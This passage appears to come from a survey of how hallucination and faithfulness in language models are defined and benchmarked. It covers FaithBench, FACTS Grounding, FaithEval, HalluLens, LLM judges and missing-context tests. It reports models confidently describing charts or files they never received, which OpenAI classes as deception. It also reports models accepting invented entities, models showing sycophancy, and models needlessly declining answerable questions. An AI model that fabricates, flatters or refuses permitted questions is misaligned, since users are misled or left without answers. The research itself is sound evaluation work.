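The document alone does not imply the sentence, but the document and outside knowledge together do. If the two together do not imply it, and the document does not contradict it, the sentence is Fabricated. Knowledge of the language does not count as part of *E*. This makes the rule more precise but leaves some cases open to doubt, since someone could argue that "wearing the green jacket" is a golfing idiom for winning the Masters.

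### True claims that the document lacks

Other outside knowledge adds new information but does not help interpret the document. In the study by Cao and colleagues, for example, a summary gave Mr Juncker a title that was not in the document.

Judging such additions takes two steps. Cao and colleagues had annotators first check whether each name, place, date or number followed from the article. If it did not, the annotators looked for it in sources such as Wikipedia and Google. If they found nothing to confirm or refute it, they labelled it non-factual, so that category includes both false and unverified additions.

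Judging whether an item is true is also harder for a program than judging whether it is hallucinated. Checking only whether the item's words occurred in the article was right about hallucination 92.9 percent of the time, but right about truth only 81.3 percent of the time. Cao and colleagues built a classifier that also compared how probable the item was with and without the article. It barely improved on the first figure but raised the second to 91 percent. They then used the classifier to train a summariser, penalising only the additions it classed as non-factual. A developer who regards every addition as a fault would have penalised the true ones as well.

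There is a good case for each policy. Adding Juncker's title helps readers understand the news. But readers cannot tell true additions from false ones without looking them up, and roughly half of the additions Cao and colleagues found were false or unverified. In medicine or law, where people may act on a summary without opening the original, that seems a strong reason to forbid additions altogether. It also helps if the user settles the matter in the instruction, for example by telling the model to use only the document.

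A strict rule mislabels answers when the evaluator wants to measure truth. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examined automatic labels that treated correct elaborations as hallucinations because the reference text did not contain them. When the researchers removed the elaborations from a set of answers, the share of acceptable answers wrongly labelled as hallucinations (the false-positive rate) fell from 52.9 to 23.2 percent. The paper accepts the strict rule for summaries and for answers from retrieved documents, but objects to benchmarks that set out to test factual correctness and then use labels for faithfulness.

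### Hedges and merged statements

A reply can also go wrong by changing how certain a claim is. An article that Rashkin and colleagues used describes a season in a lower division for the football club Blackpool as "expected to be confirmed". The journalist's summary keeps that uncertainty by saying the club is "set to be relegated". If a model wrote that Blackpool had been relegated, the sentence would fail the test because it presents an expectation as a fact, even if the relegation followed a week later.

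Adding a hedge is less clear-cut. If a museum's notice gives an opening time of 10, a reply that the museum "may open at 10" makes a weaker claim, so a checker who looks only for logical implication might accept it. But the reply suggests a doubt that the notice does not contain. Rashkin and colleagues ask annotators to think like journalists and consider whether the writer of the source would accept the wording as accurate. The added hedge probably fails that standard.

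Some errors come from combining statements that are correct separately. One source in the annotators' instructions names two basketball players who won an award four times and four others who won it three times. The reply lists all six as winning it four times. In an article about a featherweight title fight, José Aldo is to defend a title for the eighth time against Conor McGregor, but a summary attributes the eight defences to McGregor. Every name and number in these replies occurs in the source, so a search for words missing from the source would not catch the errors. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whole summaries because two accurate statements can give a false impression when they appear together or in the wrong order.

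Sometimes the merged sentence is ambiguous. A summary of another article describes a factory as "relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The article supports this sentence if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the relocation. Ding and colleagues record both verdicts and label the sentence Ambiguous.

### Omissions

A summary is supposed to leave things out, but the document alone cannot determine which things, because that depends on what the reader wanted. Evaluators therefore usually score omission separately, under a heading such as coverage, relevance or instruction following. In the table-description task of Rashkin and colleagues, some cells were highlighted as the intended subject, but a description that ignored them still passed if it was accurate about the other cells.

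The exception is an omission that changes what the remaining words convey. Suppose an article reports that a drug helped patients over 60 and nobody else. Readers will take the summary "The drug helped patients" to apply to patients in general, even though it contains no invented detail. Under Rashkin and colleagues' criteria, output fails if it misrepresents the source by omitting important context.

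Neither of the two scores is enough alone. Ji and colleagues note that a summary can contain a lot of hallucinated content and still do well on ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. Conversely, a program that copies sentences will seldom hallucinate. One such program scored 99.4 percent on AIS for news summaries, against 87.2 percent for a model that wrote its own sentences and 54.1 percent for the journalists' summaries. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, point out that a model could avoid hallucination by returning the entire article.

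### Tables and translations

The meaning of a number in a table depends on its row and column headings, so models often make mistakes in describing tables because they misread them. Given the career statistics of the baseball player Manny Trillo, a model reported 1,780 hits and 1,562 stolen bases, when the table showed 1,780 games and 1,562 hits. Another model treated a row of candidates in an 1877 New York election as rivals, although they were running for different offices, and declared a probable loser the winner. The title and the text around the table are also part of the source, since a caption often doesn't make sense without them.

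Translation is stricter than summarisation about both omissions and additions. A translator has to convey everything in the source text and nothing else, so leaving out a clause or adding a helpful fact is an error.

### FaithBench

Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, collected difficult cases to see how well people and programs can judge summaries. They started with data from a public ranking run by the company Vectara, for which many models had summarised the same short passages. They kept the summaries from ten models in eight families and had five programs, called detectors, label each summary as hallucinated or not. They selected passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. After removing garbled passages and some sports stories that needed specialist knowledge, they had 75 passages and 750 summaries.

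Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked suspect spans of text and gave each a label:

- **Unwanted:** a clear hallucination that either contradicts the passage (intrinsic) or is neither supported by it nor true (extrinsic).
- **Benign:** a clear hallucination that world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports, so that a reader would accept or welcome it.
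- **Questionable:** a case on which people may reasonably differ.

A summary without such spans was labelled consistent, and any other summary took the worst label among its spans. "Extrinsic" has a narrower meaning here than in the 2022 survey, because a true addition counts as benign. The definitions don't settle how to label a true statement that contradicts the source. In an example from Bao and colleagues, a passage states that water has a smell and a reply says that water is odourless. They call the reply a hallucination even though it is true, but the definitions allow either label: benign because it is true, or unwanted because it contradicts the passage.

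At least two annotators judged each summary, and most summaries had a third. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.749 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted ones. It was 0.679 with benign as a third class, and 0.582 when questionable was the third class and benign summaries counted as consistent. The annotators first worked alone and then discussed their disagreements. Agreement in the first round was sometimes as low as zero, so the discussion seems to have raised the published figures considerably.

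The choice of labels changes the ranking of the models. The table gives the percentage of summaries that count as hallucinated under each of three rules for five of the ten models.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | All three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0 | 53.3 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0 | 64.0 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0 | 61.3 | 82.7 |
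| Command-R | 68.0 | 84.0 | 92.0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for third among the ten models under the first rule and drops to seventh under the last, because the worst problem in 21 percent of its summaries was a benign addition. These models are old, and the rates apply only to passages chosen for their difficulty.

Bao and colleagues scored detectors by counting unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated and the rest as acceptable. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two classes, so guessing gives 50 percent. The best result was 62.3 percent, from RAGAS, which used GPT-4o to check a summary claim by claim. GPT-4o reached 56.2 percent when it judged whole summaries with a simple prompt, and Vectara's open detector reached 52.0 percent. For nine of the thirteen detectors, more than 70 percent of the errors were unwanted hallucinations labeled consistent.

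These scores are low partly because of the benchmark's design. Its passages were selected based on disagreements among five programs, including Vectara's open detector and GPT-4o. The scoring rule also penalises a detector for flagging benign additions, even though they count as hallucinations under the benchmark's definition.

Tamber and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tried an easier version. They left out the benign and questionable summaries and showed the judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, human annotations of nine other summaries of the same passage. Balanced accuracy reached 84 percent. No detector they tested without such examples exceeded 68.8 percent. The method requires people to annotate several summaries of each passage first. The judge also split on the benign cases, passing 50 and failing 34.

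Ding and colleagues consider the benign and questionable labels too vague and found annotation errors connected with them. They reused FaithBench passages, added summaries by newer models and labelled 2,044 sentences under their own scheme. Annotators who labelled a sentence Out-Dependent had to cite a reliable web page that supplied the missing knowledge. About 6 percent of GPT-5's sentences were hallucinations. Separately, an average of about 9 percent of sentences across the models were Out-Dependent. How to treat outside knowledge therefore still matters in practice for newer models, even in short summaries.

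### FACTS Grounding

In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) rule out outside knowledge by instructing the model to answer only from a given document. Their benchmark, which later became one part of a four-part suite, has 1,719 prompts, 860 public and 859 private. Each contains this instruction, a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens (2,500 on average). The documents come from fields such as finance, medicine and law. The requests include questions, summaries and rewriting, but not creative writing, mathematics or anything that needs an expert. In one, a user asks how window-cleaning robots work and what they mean for window cleaners.

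The evaluation has two stages. The first disqualifies replies that evade the request. For example, a model asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter could write that the company "faced challenges", which is unlikely to be wrong but too vague to be useful. Three LLM judges (language models prompted to grade replies) check each reply for major failures to follow the request. A reply is disqualified only if all three find such a failure, and disqualified replies count as inaccurate.

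In the second stage, the same three models judge whether the reply is grounded. Everything in the reply must be supported by the prompt it answers, except content that needs no support, such as a greeting. One ungrounded claim fails the whole reply. The judging prompt chosen for two of the models rules out world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial", so most claims that are true but not supported by the original prompt should fail. Those judges still have to decide what is trivial.

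Under the one-claim rule, longer replies are more likely to fail because they contain more claims. If each claim had a 99 percent chance of being grounded, independently of the others, a reply with twenty claims would pass about 82 percent of the time. A model could therefore score near 80 percent while making very few ungrounded claims. Without the first stage, a model could improve its score by writing less.

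Jacovi and colleagues tested seven judge prompts on 402 replies that people had already labelled, about 87 percent of them as grounded. A judge that passed everything would have been right about 87 percent of the time, and none of the three judges did better than that on plain accuracy. The researchers therefore chose prompts by macro-F1. An F1 score combines how many members of a class a judge finds with how often it is right when it names that class, and macro-F1 averages the scores for the two classes. The results for the chosen prompts, in percent, were:

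| Judge | Macro-F1 | Ungrounded replies passed | Grounded replies failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.5 | 56.5 | 5.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 | 45.2 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 69.7 | 32.3 | 17.2 |

The judges passed between a third and more than half of the replies that they should have failed. These rates are uncertain because the sample contained only fifty or sixty ungrounded replies. They may also be slightly too low, because the researchers picked each prompt for its performance on this sample. The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. With the worst of the seven prompts, GPT-4o passed 98 percent of the ungrounded replies.

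Such errors compress the differences between models. If a share *g* of a model's replies is really grounded, and a judge fails a share *m* of grounded replies and passes a share *u* of ungrounded ones, the expected score is

$$g(1-m) + (1-g)\,u$$

Averaged over the three judges, *m* is about 0.11 and *u* is about 0.45. If those rates held for every model, a model with 60 percent of its replies grounded would score about 71, and one with 95 percent would score about 87. The true gap of 35 points would appear as 15 or 16 points in the scores.

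The eligibility judges were weaker still, with macro-F1 scores of 55 to 61 on 450 labelled replies. The published error rates suggest that each judge missed 63 to 81 percent of the evasive replies, though the paper does not state which class the rates refer to. The first stage removes a reply only if all three judges reject it, so it can catch no more than the most lenient judge does. Jacovi and colleagues intended this stage to remove only the worst replies. It lowered models' scores by 1 to 5 percent and reversed the order of the top two.

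In the final ranking, Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental came first with 83.6 percent and OpenAI's o1-preview came last of nine with 61.7 percent. The judges scored replies from their own models about 3 percent higher on average, so the benchmark uses judges from three companies. This reduces the advantage for any one company's models but cannot correct an error that all three judges make.

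## When the given text is wrong, incomplete or missing

FaithBench and FACTS Grounding both give the model a document that contains the information needed for the reply. In ordinary use, people paste in outdated notices, search tools fetch pages that contradict each other or don't address the question, and attachments fail to upload. A reply can then mislead the user by following the supplied text, or help by departing from it.

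### Text that contradicts the world

Suppose a misprinted medicine leaflet gives the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for adults as 40 grams, when the usual limit is 4 grams. A model should repeat the 40-gram figure only if the conflict rule gives the leaflet priority over the facts.

One possible rule is that a model should always answer from the supplied text, even when the text is wrong. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, apply it to a passage that gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding. By their definition, a model that answers 1998 has hallucinated, even though 1998 is correct. The best argument for this rule is that the user has asked about the document. Someone who requests a summary of a report wants to know what its writers claimed, including their mistakes. The model's own knowledge may also be wrong, because the document may be newer than the training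 data or concern private matters that the data didn't cover. The rule suits summaries, contract reviews and proofreading. If an editor at the drug company asks for a summary of the leaflet and the model changes the dose to 4 grams without saying so, the editor may never notice the misprint.

The alternative is for the model to correct the error or at least flag it. The best argument for this is that people often consult a document to find out about the world. If a leaflet wrongly gives the safe limit for paracetamol as 40 grams, a patient who pastes it in and asks how much is safe wants the real limit. Repeating the leaflet's figure would be faithful to the text but could kill the patient, so the rule is right for medical advice. But models also make bad corrections. If a museum raised its price last month, a model with older training data may change the new price in a document back to the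 old one.

A good reply can often satisfy both rules by separating the document's claim from the correction: "The leaflet gives 40 grams, but this looks like a misprint, since the usual limit for adults is 4 grams." A detector that compares every claim with the leaflet would wrongly reject this reply, because the leaflet contradicts the last part. It needs to identify which claims are about the leaflet and check the rest against a medical reference. A detector with only the medical reference would make the opposite mistake and accept the editor's summary. Asking the model the same question several times and looking for disagreement is not a reliable substitute, as Hajji and colleagues found that such methods generally fail when the error is a departure from the supplied text. A model that answers from memory may give the same answer every time.

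Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, tested how well models follow the rule that the given text takes precedence over what they already know. Their benchmark has about 4,900 questions, each with a long passage that a language model had altered or invented. About 1,000 of these passages are counterfactual. To make them, the researchers took school science questions with three to five answer options and had a model write several paragraphs of false evidence for a wrong option. In one example, the question is why a tree branch floats on water and the passage describes wood as magnetic, so the expected answer is that wood is magnetic. The researchers explicitly instructed models to use only the information in the passage.

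GPT-4o answered 96.3 percent of the science questions correctly with no passage, but when given the false passages, it chose the answer they supported only 47.5 percent of the time. People scored 95 percent on a sample of the same task, so the passages were clear enough. Bang and colleagues say the models often reverted to common knowledge. The study's models all date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates do not apply to current ones.

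A low score on this test means that a model disobeyed an explicit instruction, which would be a serious fault in a contract review. The developer of a medical chatbot might prefer a model that resists false passages. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) describes a similar test, in which the context assigns a famous person to the wrong country, for example India instead of the United States. The paper calls the answer "United States" resistance to the context and the answer "India" reliance on it, though it also treats reliance as the ideal. *FaithEval* cannot show whether a model would have pointed out the error if allowed to, because its prompt calls for "the exact answer" and leaves little room for a comment.

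### Passages that contradict each other

When two supplied passages disagree, the model should report both versions and where each comes from, and favor one only if there is a reason to, such as a later date. If the notice lists the museum's price as 8 euros and the more recent website lists it as 12, the model can report both and advise the visitor to expect 12.

Some passages only seem to contradict each other. In an example from *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a user asks what sport Mia plays. In one passage, Mia from New York plays basketball, and in another, Mia from California plays volleyball. These are two people, so the passages do not conflict, and a model can answer for each.

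Each answer in such cases has a passage that supports it, so a detector that stops at the first supporting passage will accept both 8 euros and 12 euros. The detector also has to search the other passages for conflicting claims, check that they concern the same person, place and date, and then apply the conflict rule. The conflict may also be between a passage and what the user wrote. In the Freedonia example from Liu and colleagues, the question places the country on the east coast above New York, while the retrieved document describes it as fictional. They give the document priority, so the reply's claim that the capital lies on the eastern coast is false, even though it follows the question.

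*FaithEval* has about 1,500 questions of this kind. For each one, a language model rewrote a passage to support a different answer, and the researchers placed the original and altered versions side by side. In one pair, the tiger in *Life of Pi* is named Richard Parker in the first document and William Shakespeare in the second. Three human annotators checked every item, and the researchers kept those that a majority accepted. The prompt told models to answer "conflict" if the context contained conflicting information or several answers.

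OpenAI's GPT-4 models averaged about 89 percent, but Microsoft's much smaller Phi-3 models averaged under 6 percent. The difficulty seems to lie in comparing the passages, because most models did as well on the altered passages alone as on the originals, and Cohere's Command R did better on the altered ones (88 percent against 81).

*FaithEval* doesn't allow a model to settle the conflict from memory, which is stricter than most users would want. Anyone who knows the novel can tell that Richard Parker is right, and a useful reply would give that name and mention the faulty document. The rule is reasonable if the aim is to test whether models detect contradictions, since in practice a model may have no other information about the matter.

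Telling a model to look for conflicts can make it less accurate when there are none. When Ming and colleagues added the same instruction to questions with normal, consistent passages, average accuracy fell from 90 to 85 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85 to 83 percent for GPT-4o. They call this sycophancy, meaning that a model adjusts its answer to what the user seems to expect. Whether the instruction is worth using depends on how often conflicts occur. Suppose GPT-4o caught 89 percent of conflicts with the instruction and none without it, and every mistake mattered equally. The instruction would then do more good than harm if more than about 2 percent of prompts contained a conflict.

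*Thomson* (2026), which describes a language model for legal work, uses only the contradictory and unanswerable questions from *FaithEval*. It relates them to the legal tasks of noticing contradictions among retrieved documents and declining to answer when the case materials are incomplete.

### Text that lacks the answer

If a user gives the model a museum notice with no closing time and asks when the museum shuts, the model should say that the notice doesn't include a closing time. It may also give one from another source if it names that source and the user hasn't restricted it to the notice.

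The remaining 2,400 or so questions in *FaithEval* test this case. A language model removed the evidence for the answer from passages in ten existing question-answering datasets and sometimes added sentences to keep the text coherent. Human annotators agreed with over 98 percent of the results. In one example, the question is whether more commuters in Dallas in 2009 shared cars or used public transport. The passage gives figures only for 2015, when 12.8 percent shared cars and 3.5 percent used public transport. The expected answer is "unknown", although car sharing is a sensible guess. The prompt included an instruction to give that answer if the information was missing.

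Every model scored between 13.6 and 68.4 percentage points lower on these passages than on the originals. Phi-3-medium dropped the most, from 75.8 percent on the originals, close to the best score of 80.1 percent, to 7.4 percent on the altered passages. A model that is good at finding answers can therefore still fail to notice when they are missing. Asking models to explain their reasoning after a brief answer helped, but the best result was still only 71.8 percent. Part of that gain might come from the scoring, which accepts any response that mentions the expected answer, since a longer response has more chances to mention it.

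Ming and colleagues knew which passages lacked the answer because they had removed it, but with ordinary passages someone has to check. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient for a question if the information in it allows at least one plausible answer. Sufficiency can be judged before anyone has proposed an answer, whereas the "according to" test in the previous section checks whether the source supports a particular answer. A context that supports a given answer is sufficient, but a context can be sufficient without supporting that answer.

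Under this definition, a context is insufficient if it lacks a link needed to reach the answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes the context sufficient. A context with contradictory information is insufficient unless something in it resolves the contradiction. But a context that states a wrong answer clearly, like the misprinted leaflet, is sufficient, so whether the answer is true has to be checked separately.

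To automate the judgement, Joren and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example. It agreed with human labels on 93 percent of 115 difficult cases (about eight mistakes). An entailment model, a classifier that decides whether one text follows from another, agreed on 83 percent, although it was also given the correct answer. Checking whether the correct answer appeared in the text gave 81 percent. These differences are small and come from a small sample, but only methods that work without the correct answer are useful while a chatbot is running.

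Joren and colleagues then used Gemini's labels to examine three question-answering benchmarks. In Musique, whose questions require a model to combine several facts, 55.4 percent of the contexts were insufficient, even though the dataset supplies the passages. An evaluator who assumed that every question was answerable would often penalise models for rightly declining to answer.

Adding retrieved passages made models abstain less often. The abstention rate fell from 84.1 to 52 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4 to 31.2 percent for GPT-4o and from 100 to 18.6 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of this drop is desirable, since the passages made more questions answerable. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context may make a model more confident.

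The leading models also correctly answered 35 to 62 percent of the questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues think most of these answers came from knowledge acquired in training. In other cases, the model guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question, or the passages supplied one step and the model knew the next. Joren and colleagues count these replies as correct because they want models to combine the context with their own knowledge. *FaithEval* would count the same replies as failures, because its prompt restricts the model to the context and the correct answer is "unknown". The two studies' hallucination rates therefore measure different things, although their questions are similar.

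### Justified and evasive abstentions

A model can avoid unsupported claims by declining every question. A support check, which compares the claims in a reply with the source, will not detect this. The table applies a support check to four replies about the museum notice.

| Question | Reply | Support check | Does the notice answer the question? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does it open? | "At 10" | Pass | Yes | Good answer |
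| When does it open? | "I don't know" | Pass | Yes | Evasive abstention |
| When does it shut? | "I don't know" | Pass | No | Justified abstention |
| When does it shut? | "At 6" | Fail | No | Unsupported answer |

The two abstentions use the same words and make no claim about the museum, so the support check has nothing to compare with the notice. A test of answerability can separate the evasive abstention from the justified one because it ignores the reply and checks whether the notice can answer the question.

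Asking the model to explain its abstention does not remove the problem. Even when the claim "The notice does not give a closing time" is true, an entailment model may mark it as unsupported, because a notice rarely contains a statement about what it leaves out. A justified abstention is then penalised. To verify the claim, the detector has to search the whole notice for a closing time, which amounts to testing whether the question can be answered from the notice.

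*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) builds this distinction into the evaluation. Each question comes with two contexts, one that contains the key information and one from which a small edit has removed it. A faithful model should answer with the first context and abstain with the second. A model that always abstains would be right on half the contexts if they were scored separately. If the evaluator requires the right behaviour on both contexts in a pair, that model would score zero, as would one that always answers. The edit needs to be small because a model could otherwise learn to abstain whenever a passage looked unrelated to the question, without checking whether the key information was there.

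A chatbot can also use an answerability test to decide whether to reply. The simplest policy is to abstain whenever the context is insufficient. This suits a chatbot that must answer only from the supplied text, but one that may also use its own knowledge would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the label for whether the context was sufficient with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be right, and abstained when the combined score was too low. In many settings, this raised the share of correct answers among the questions the model answered by 2 to 10 percent compared with using the model's estimate alone. On the Musique dataset, the combined score gave no benefit for Gemma, a smaller model that answered few questions correctly.

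Answerability is harder to define when the user wants a summary. Joren and colleagues give the example of a request to summarise reviews of five-star hotels in Mallorca. If the supplied reviews don't mention how many stars each hotel has, the model can still summarise them, but it can't check whether they are the reviews the user wanted.

### Documents that never arrived

If a user writes "Summarise the attached report" but the upload failed, the assistant should say that no report arrived and ask for it. Any description of the report's contents would be invented.

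In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI describes a test in which it removed all the charts from the prompts in CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. Its o3 model still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests with important content removed and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete the task. GPT-5's low rate may partly reflect how closely the test resembled this training.

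Later results were less encouraging. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, separates prompts that demand a strict answer format, such as a single integer, from prompts that allow a freer answer. It also tests missing text by asking the model to look something up when its web browser returns only errors. The table gives the percentage of replies counted as failures for the reasoning version of each model.

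| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing charts, formats not separated | 87 | 9 | – | – |
| Missing charts, strict format | – | – | 34.3 | 88.8 |
| Missing charts, lenient format | – | – | 34.1 | 54 |
| Broken web browser | 61 | 11 | 9.4 | 9.1 |

OpenAI attributes GPT-5.2's high rate partly to the strict output format. A model told to output only an integer can't report a missing chart without breaking the instruction, and GPT-5.2 prioritized the instruction. The figures only partly support this explanation, because GPT-5.2 still failed on 54 percent of the prompts with a lenient format, and the format made almost no difference to GPT-5.1. GPT-5's rate of 9 percent is not directly comparable with the later figures, because the later test divides the prompts differently.

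GPT-5.2 did not get worse when the browser was broken. This may be because the browser returns an error message, whereas nothing in the prompt indicates that a chart is missing. A failed upload of a text document may resemble either test, depending on whether the software reports the failure to the model.

Recent models also differ in how readily they ask for missing information. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that, in conversations about health, GPT-5.4 sought much less context than GPT-5.2 and was weaker when information might be missing. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, fills in routine gaps from context and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. If the user has asked for a summary of a report that is missing, asking for the report could plainly change the outcome.

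OpenAI classes confident answers about missing charts as deception, though they also fit the broad sense of hallucination. An ordinary check of whether the reference supports each claim works badly for these answers. If the reference is empty, it contains none of the reply's claims about the chart, so the whole reply fails if absent claims count as false and passes if they count as unknown. If the evaluator has the chart and checks the reply against it, a correct guess will pass even though the model never saw the chart.

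Such guesses can be surprisingly accurate. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports on a study in which models achieved up to 99 percent of their usual accuracy on medical image benchmarks without the images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays, and it outperformed both leading models and radiologists. A detector therefore has to inspect the prompt as well as the answer. If the user refers to a file that is missing from the prompt, a reply that describes the file is unfounded, even if every detail is right.

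## A question with no source text

Suppose someone asks a model "Who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951?" and attaches nothing. The question sets the topic and asks for a person's name, but it supplies almost no evidence. It implies that someone relieved MacArthur of a post that month, which doesn't help to tell a right name from a wrong one. Whoever checks the answer needs an outside reference.

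### Choosing an outside reference

Suppose the model replies that President Truman dismissed MacArthur on 11 April and replaced him with Matthew Ridgway. The checker must verify a name, a date and a successor, but not every possible reference covers them.

A short answer key takes the least work to use. Liu and colleagues treat it as a special case of their framework, in which judging truth means checking whether an answer is in a fixed set. With a key that contains only "Truman", a judge can check the name but not the date or the successor, and a judge who treats the key as complete will fail the reply for including those details. The key also commits the judge to one reading of the question. "Relieved" can mean "dismissed", which Truman did, or "took over from", which Ridgway did, so a judge using a key with one name may fail a correct answer.

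The facts of the world cover all three claims and anything else the model might add, but the evaluator has to find an authoritative source for those facts and choose a date if they can change. A program can use pages found by search to check long replies and recent events claim by claim, but the reference then depends on the query and the day of the search. A search may also return a page that repeats a common error, and finding nothing does not prove a claim false.

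With the training data as the reference, the evaluator asks whether the model had a basis for its answer. This can separate invention from ignorance of recent events. For example, a museum may have raised its price from 8 to 12 euros after a model's training data ended. If someone asks the model for the price without supplying a notice or a website, the verdict depends on the reference:

| Reference | Reply of 8 euros | Reply of 12 euros |
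|---|---|---|
| Today's facts | False | True |
| The model's training data | Supported | Unsupported |
| Answer key from before the rise | Correct | Wrong |
| Pages found by search | Depends on the pages | Depends on the pages |

### HalluLens and the training data

Bang and colleagues built the HalluLens benchmark around models' training data. They argue that a model should be judged only against the information it had access to, which avoids disputes over what is true. They therefore class TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, as a test of factuality rather than hallucination, because models often learned those misconceptions from their training data.

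They say that in a test of this kind, the evaluator must know whether the answer is in the training data, and the scoring must account for refusals. HalluLens has three such tests and generates new questions for each evaluation so that models cannot memorise them.

PreciseWikiQA consists of 5,000 short questions, including the one about MacArthur. A program picks sections of Wikipedia articles, and a language model writes a question about each section, then writes an answer in a separate step. The articles range from obscure ones to central ones that many links lead to. In a sample the researchers checked, 97.2 percent of the answers in the key were right. An LLM judge first decides whether a reply is a refusal and, if not, compares it with the key. Since every question should have an answer in the training data, a reply the judge can't verify counts as a hallucination.

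LongWiki has 250 requests that need an answer of at least a paragraph, such as one about the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on Réunion. One model splits the answer into claims, a search step finds the five most relevant Wikipedia passages for each claim, and a model decides whether the passages support the claim. Bang and colleagues did not use web search because the web may contain facts newer than the training data.

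NonExistentRefusal tests how models respond to questions about things that do not exist. A program makes some of the names, such as "Penapis lusitanica", by mixing words from the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. Language models invent the rest, which are names of businesses, events and product brands, and a web search confirms that nothing has those names. A reply that treats the thing as real counts as a false acceptance.

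The table gives results for five of the thirteen models, in percent. The first three columns of figures come from PreciseWikiQA.

| Model | Declined | Wrong when it answered | Correct | LongWiki claims supported | Invented things accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 45.2 | 52.6 | 71.0 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 56.9 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 48.4 | 8.7 | 45.4 | 13.2 |
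| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7 | 56.2 | 19.0 | 57.0 | 36.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8 | 81.2 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 86.4 |

All of these models date from 2024, so the rates don't describe current ones, but they show how much a model's results depend on how readily it declines to answer. GPT-4o answered nearly every question and gave the most correct answers, but it also described two in five of the invented things as real. Llama 3.1 405B rarely did this, but it declined more than half of the questions that had answers.

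The task mattered even more. Bang and colleagues report that GPT-4o's hallucination rate in December 2024 was 1.5 percent on Vectara's ranking, where models summarise a supplied text. Its rate on PreciseWikiQA was about thirty times as high.

### What outsiders cannot inspect

The weakness of this approach is that Wikipedia can represent only part of the training data, and outsiders seldom get to see the rest. Under Bang and colleagues' definition, a statement is not a hallucination if anything in that data supports it. An answer that contradicts a Wikipedia article the model was probably trained on could still agree with an old newspaper or forum post elsewhere in the data. Some of the wrong answers on PreciseWikiQA may therefore not be hallucinations by the benchmark's own definition, and outsiders cannot tell how many.

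LongWiki has a similar problem, because it counts a true claim that the model learned from a book as unsupported if the retrieved Wikipedia passages do not contain it. In practice, both tests compare replies with Wikipedia, much as a factuality test might. They differ from a factuality test mainly in asking only about what the model has probably read and in reporting refusals.

The invented names avoid most of this difficulty, since no training data should describe a plant whose name a program has just made up. But some replies are hard to classify. Claude models often named a region or a genus for an invented plant and added that they could say little more with confidence, which is more cautious than a full description but still treats the plant as real. Google's Gemma models declined to discuss any medicine, real or invented, so their refusals don't show that they recognised the invented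 ones.

### When declining is the right answer

If a user supplies a document, a checker can look for the answer there to decide whether "I don't know" is justified. Without a document, a question such as the one about MacArthur still has an answer, and the checker needs to find out whether the model could have given it.

Bang and colleagues call every refusal on PreciseWikiQA a "false refusal" because the answer was in the training data, but a model does not retain everything it was trained on. If it did not retain an obscure article, a guess would probably be wrong, and declining is the honest response. The Llama and Claude models did decline more often on the most obscure articles, as one would expect if they could partly detect what they don't know. Evaluators could separate needless refusals from justified ones by asking the model for its best guess after it declines and checking how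 often the guess is right.

### Judging a reply against the question

Some faults can be detected without any outside reference. If a user asks who relieved MacArthur and the model replies that MacArthur commanded United Nations forces in Korea, the reply is true but answers a different question. A checker who looks only for false claims will pass it, so the evaluation needs a separate test of relevance.

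A reply can also contradict the question, for example by dating MacArthur's dismissal to 1952. We can't tell from the question alone which of the two is wrong. If the user had typed "April 1952" by mistake, a reply that corrected the year would contradict the question but would be better than one that repeated the mistake. The question should take priority only when the user stipulates something, as in "Imagine that MacArthur had kept his command".

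The opposite fault is to accept a false premise. Someone might ask, "When did Alberta become a US state?" The reply "In 1905" looks harmless, and a search for Alberta and 1905 will turn up plenty of support, because Alberta became a Canadian province that year. The error appears only when the checker expands the reply into a full sentence, "Alberta became a US state in 1905". A detector for such errors has to check the question's premises as well as the reply's explicit claims. A good reply would correct the premise and might add when Alberta became a province.

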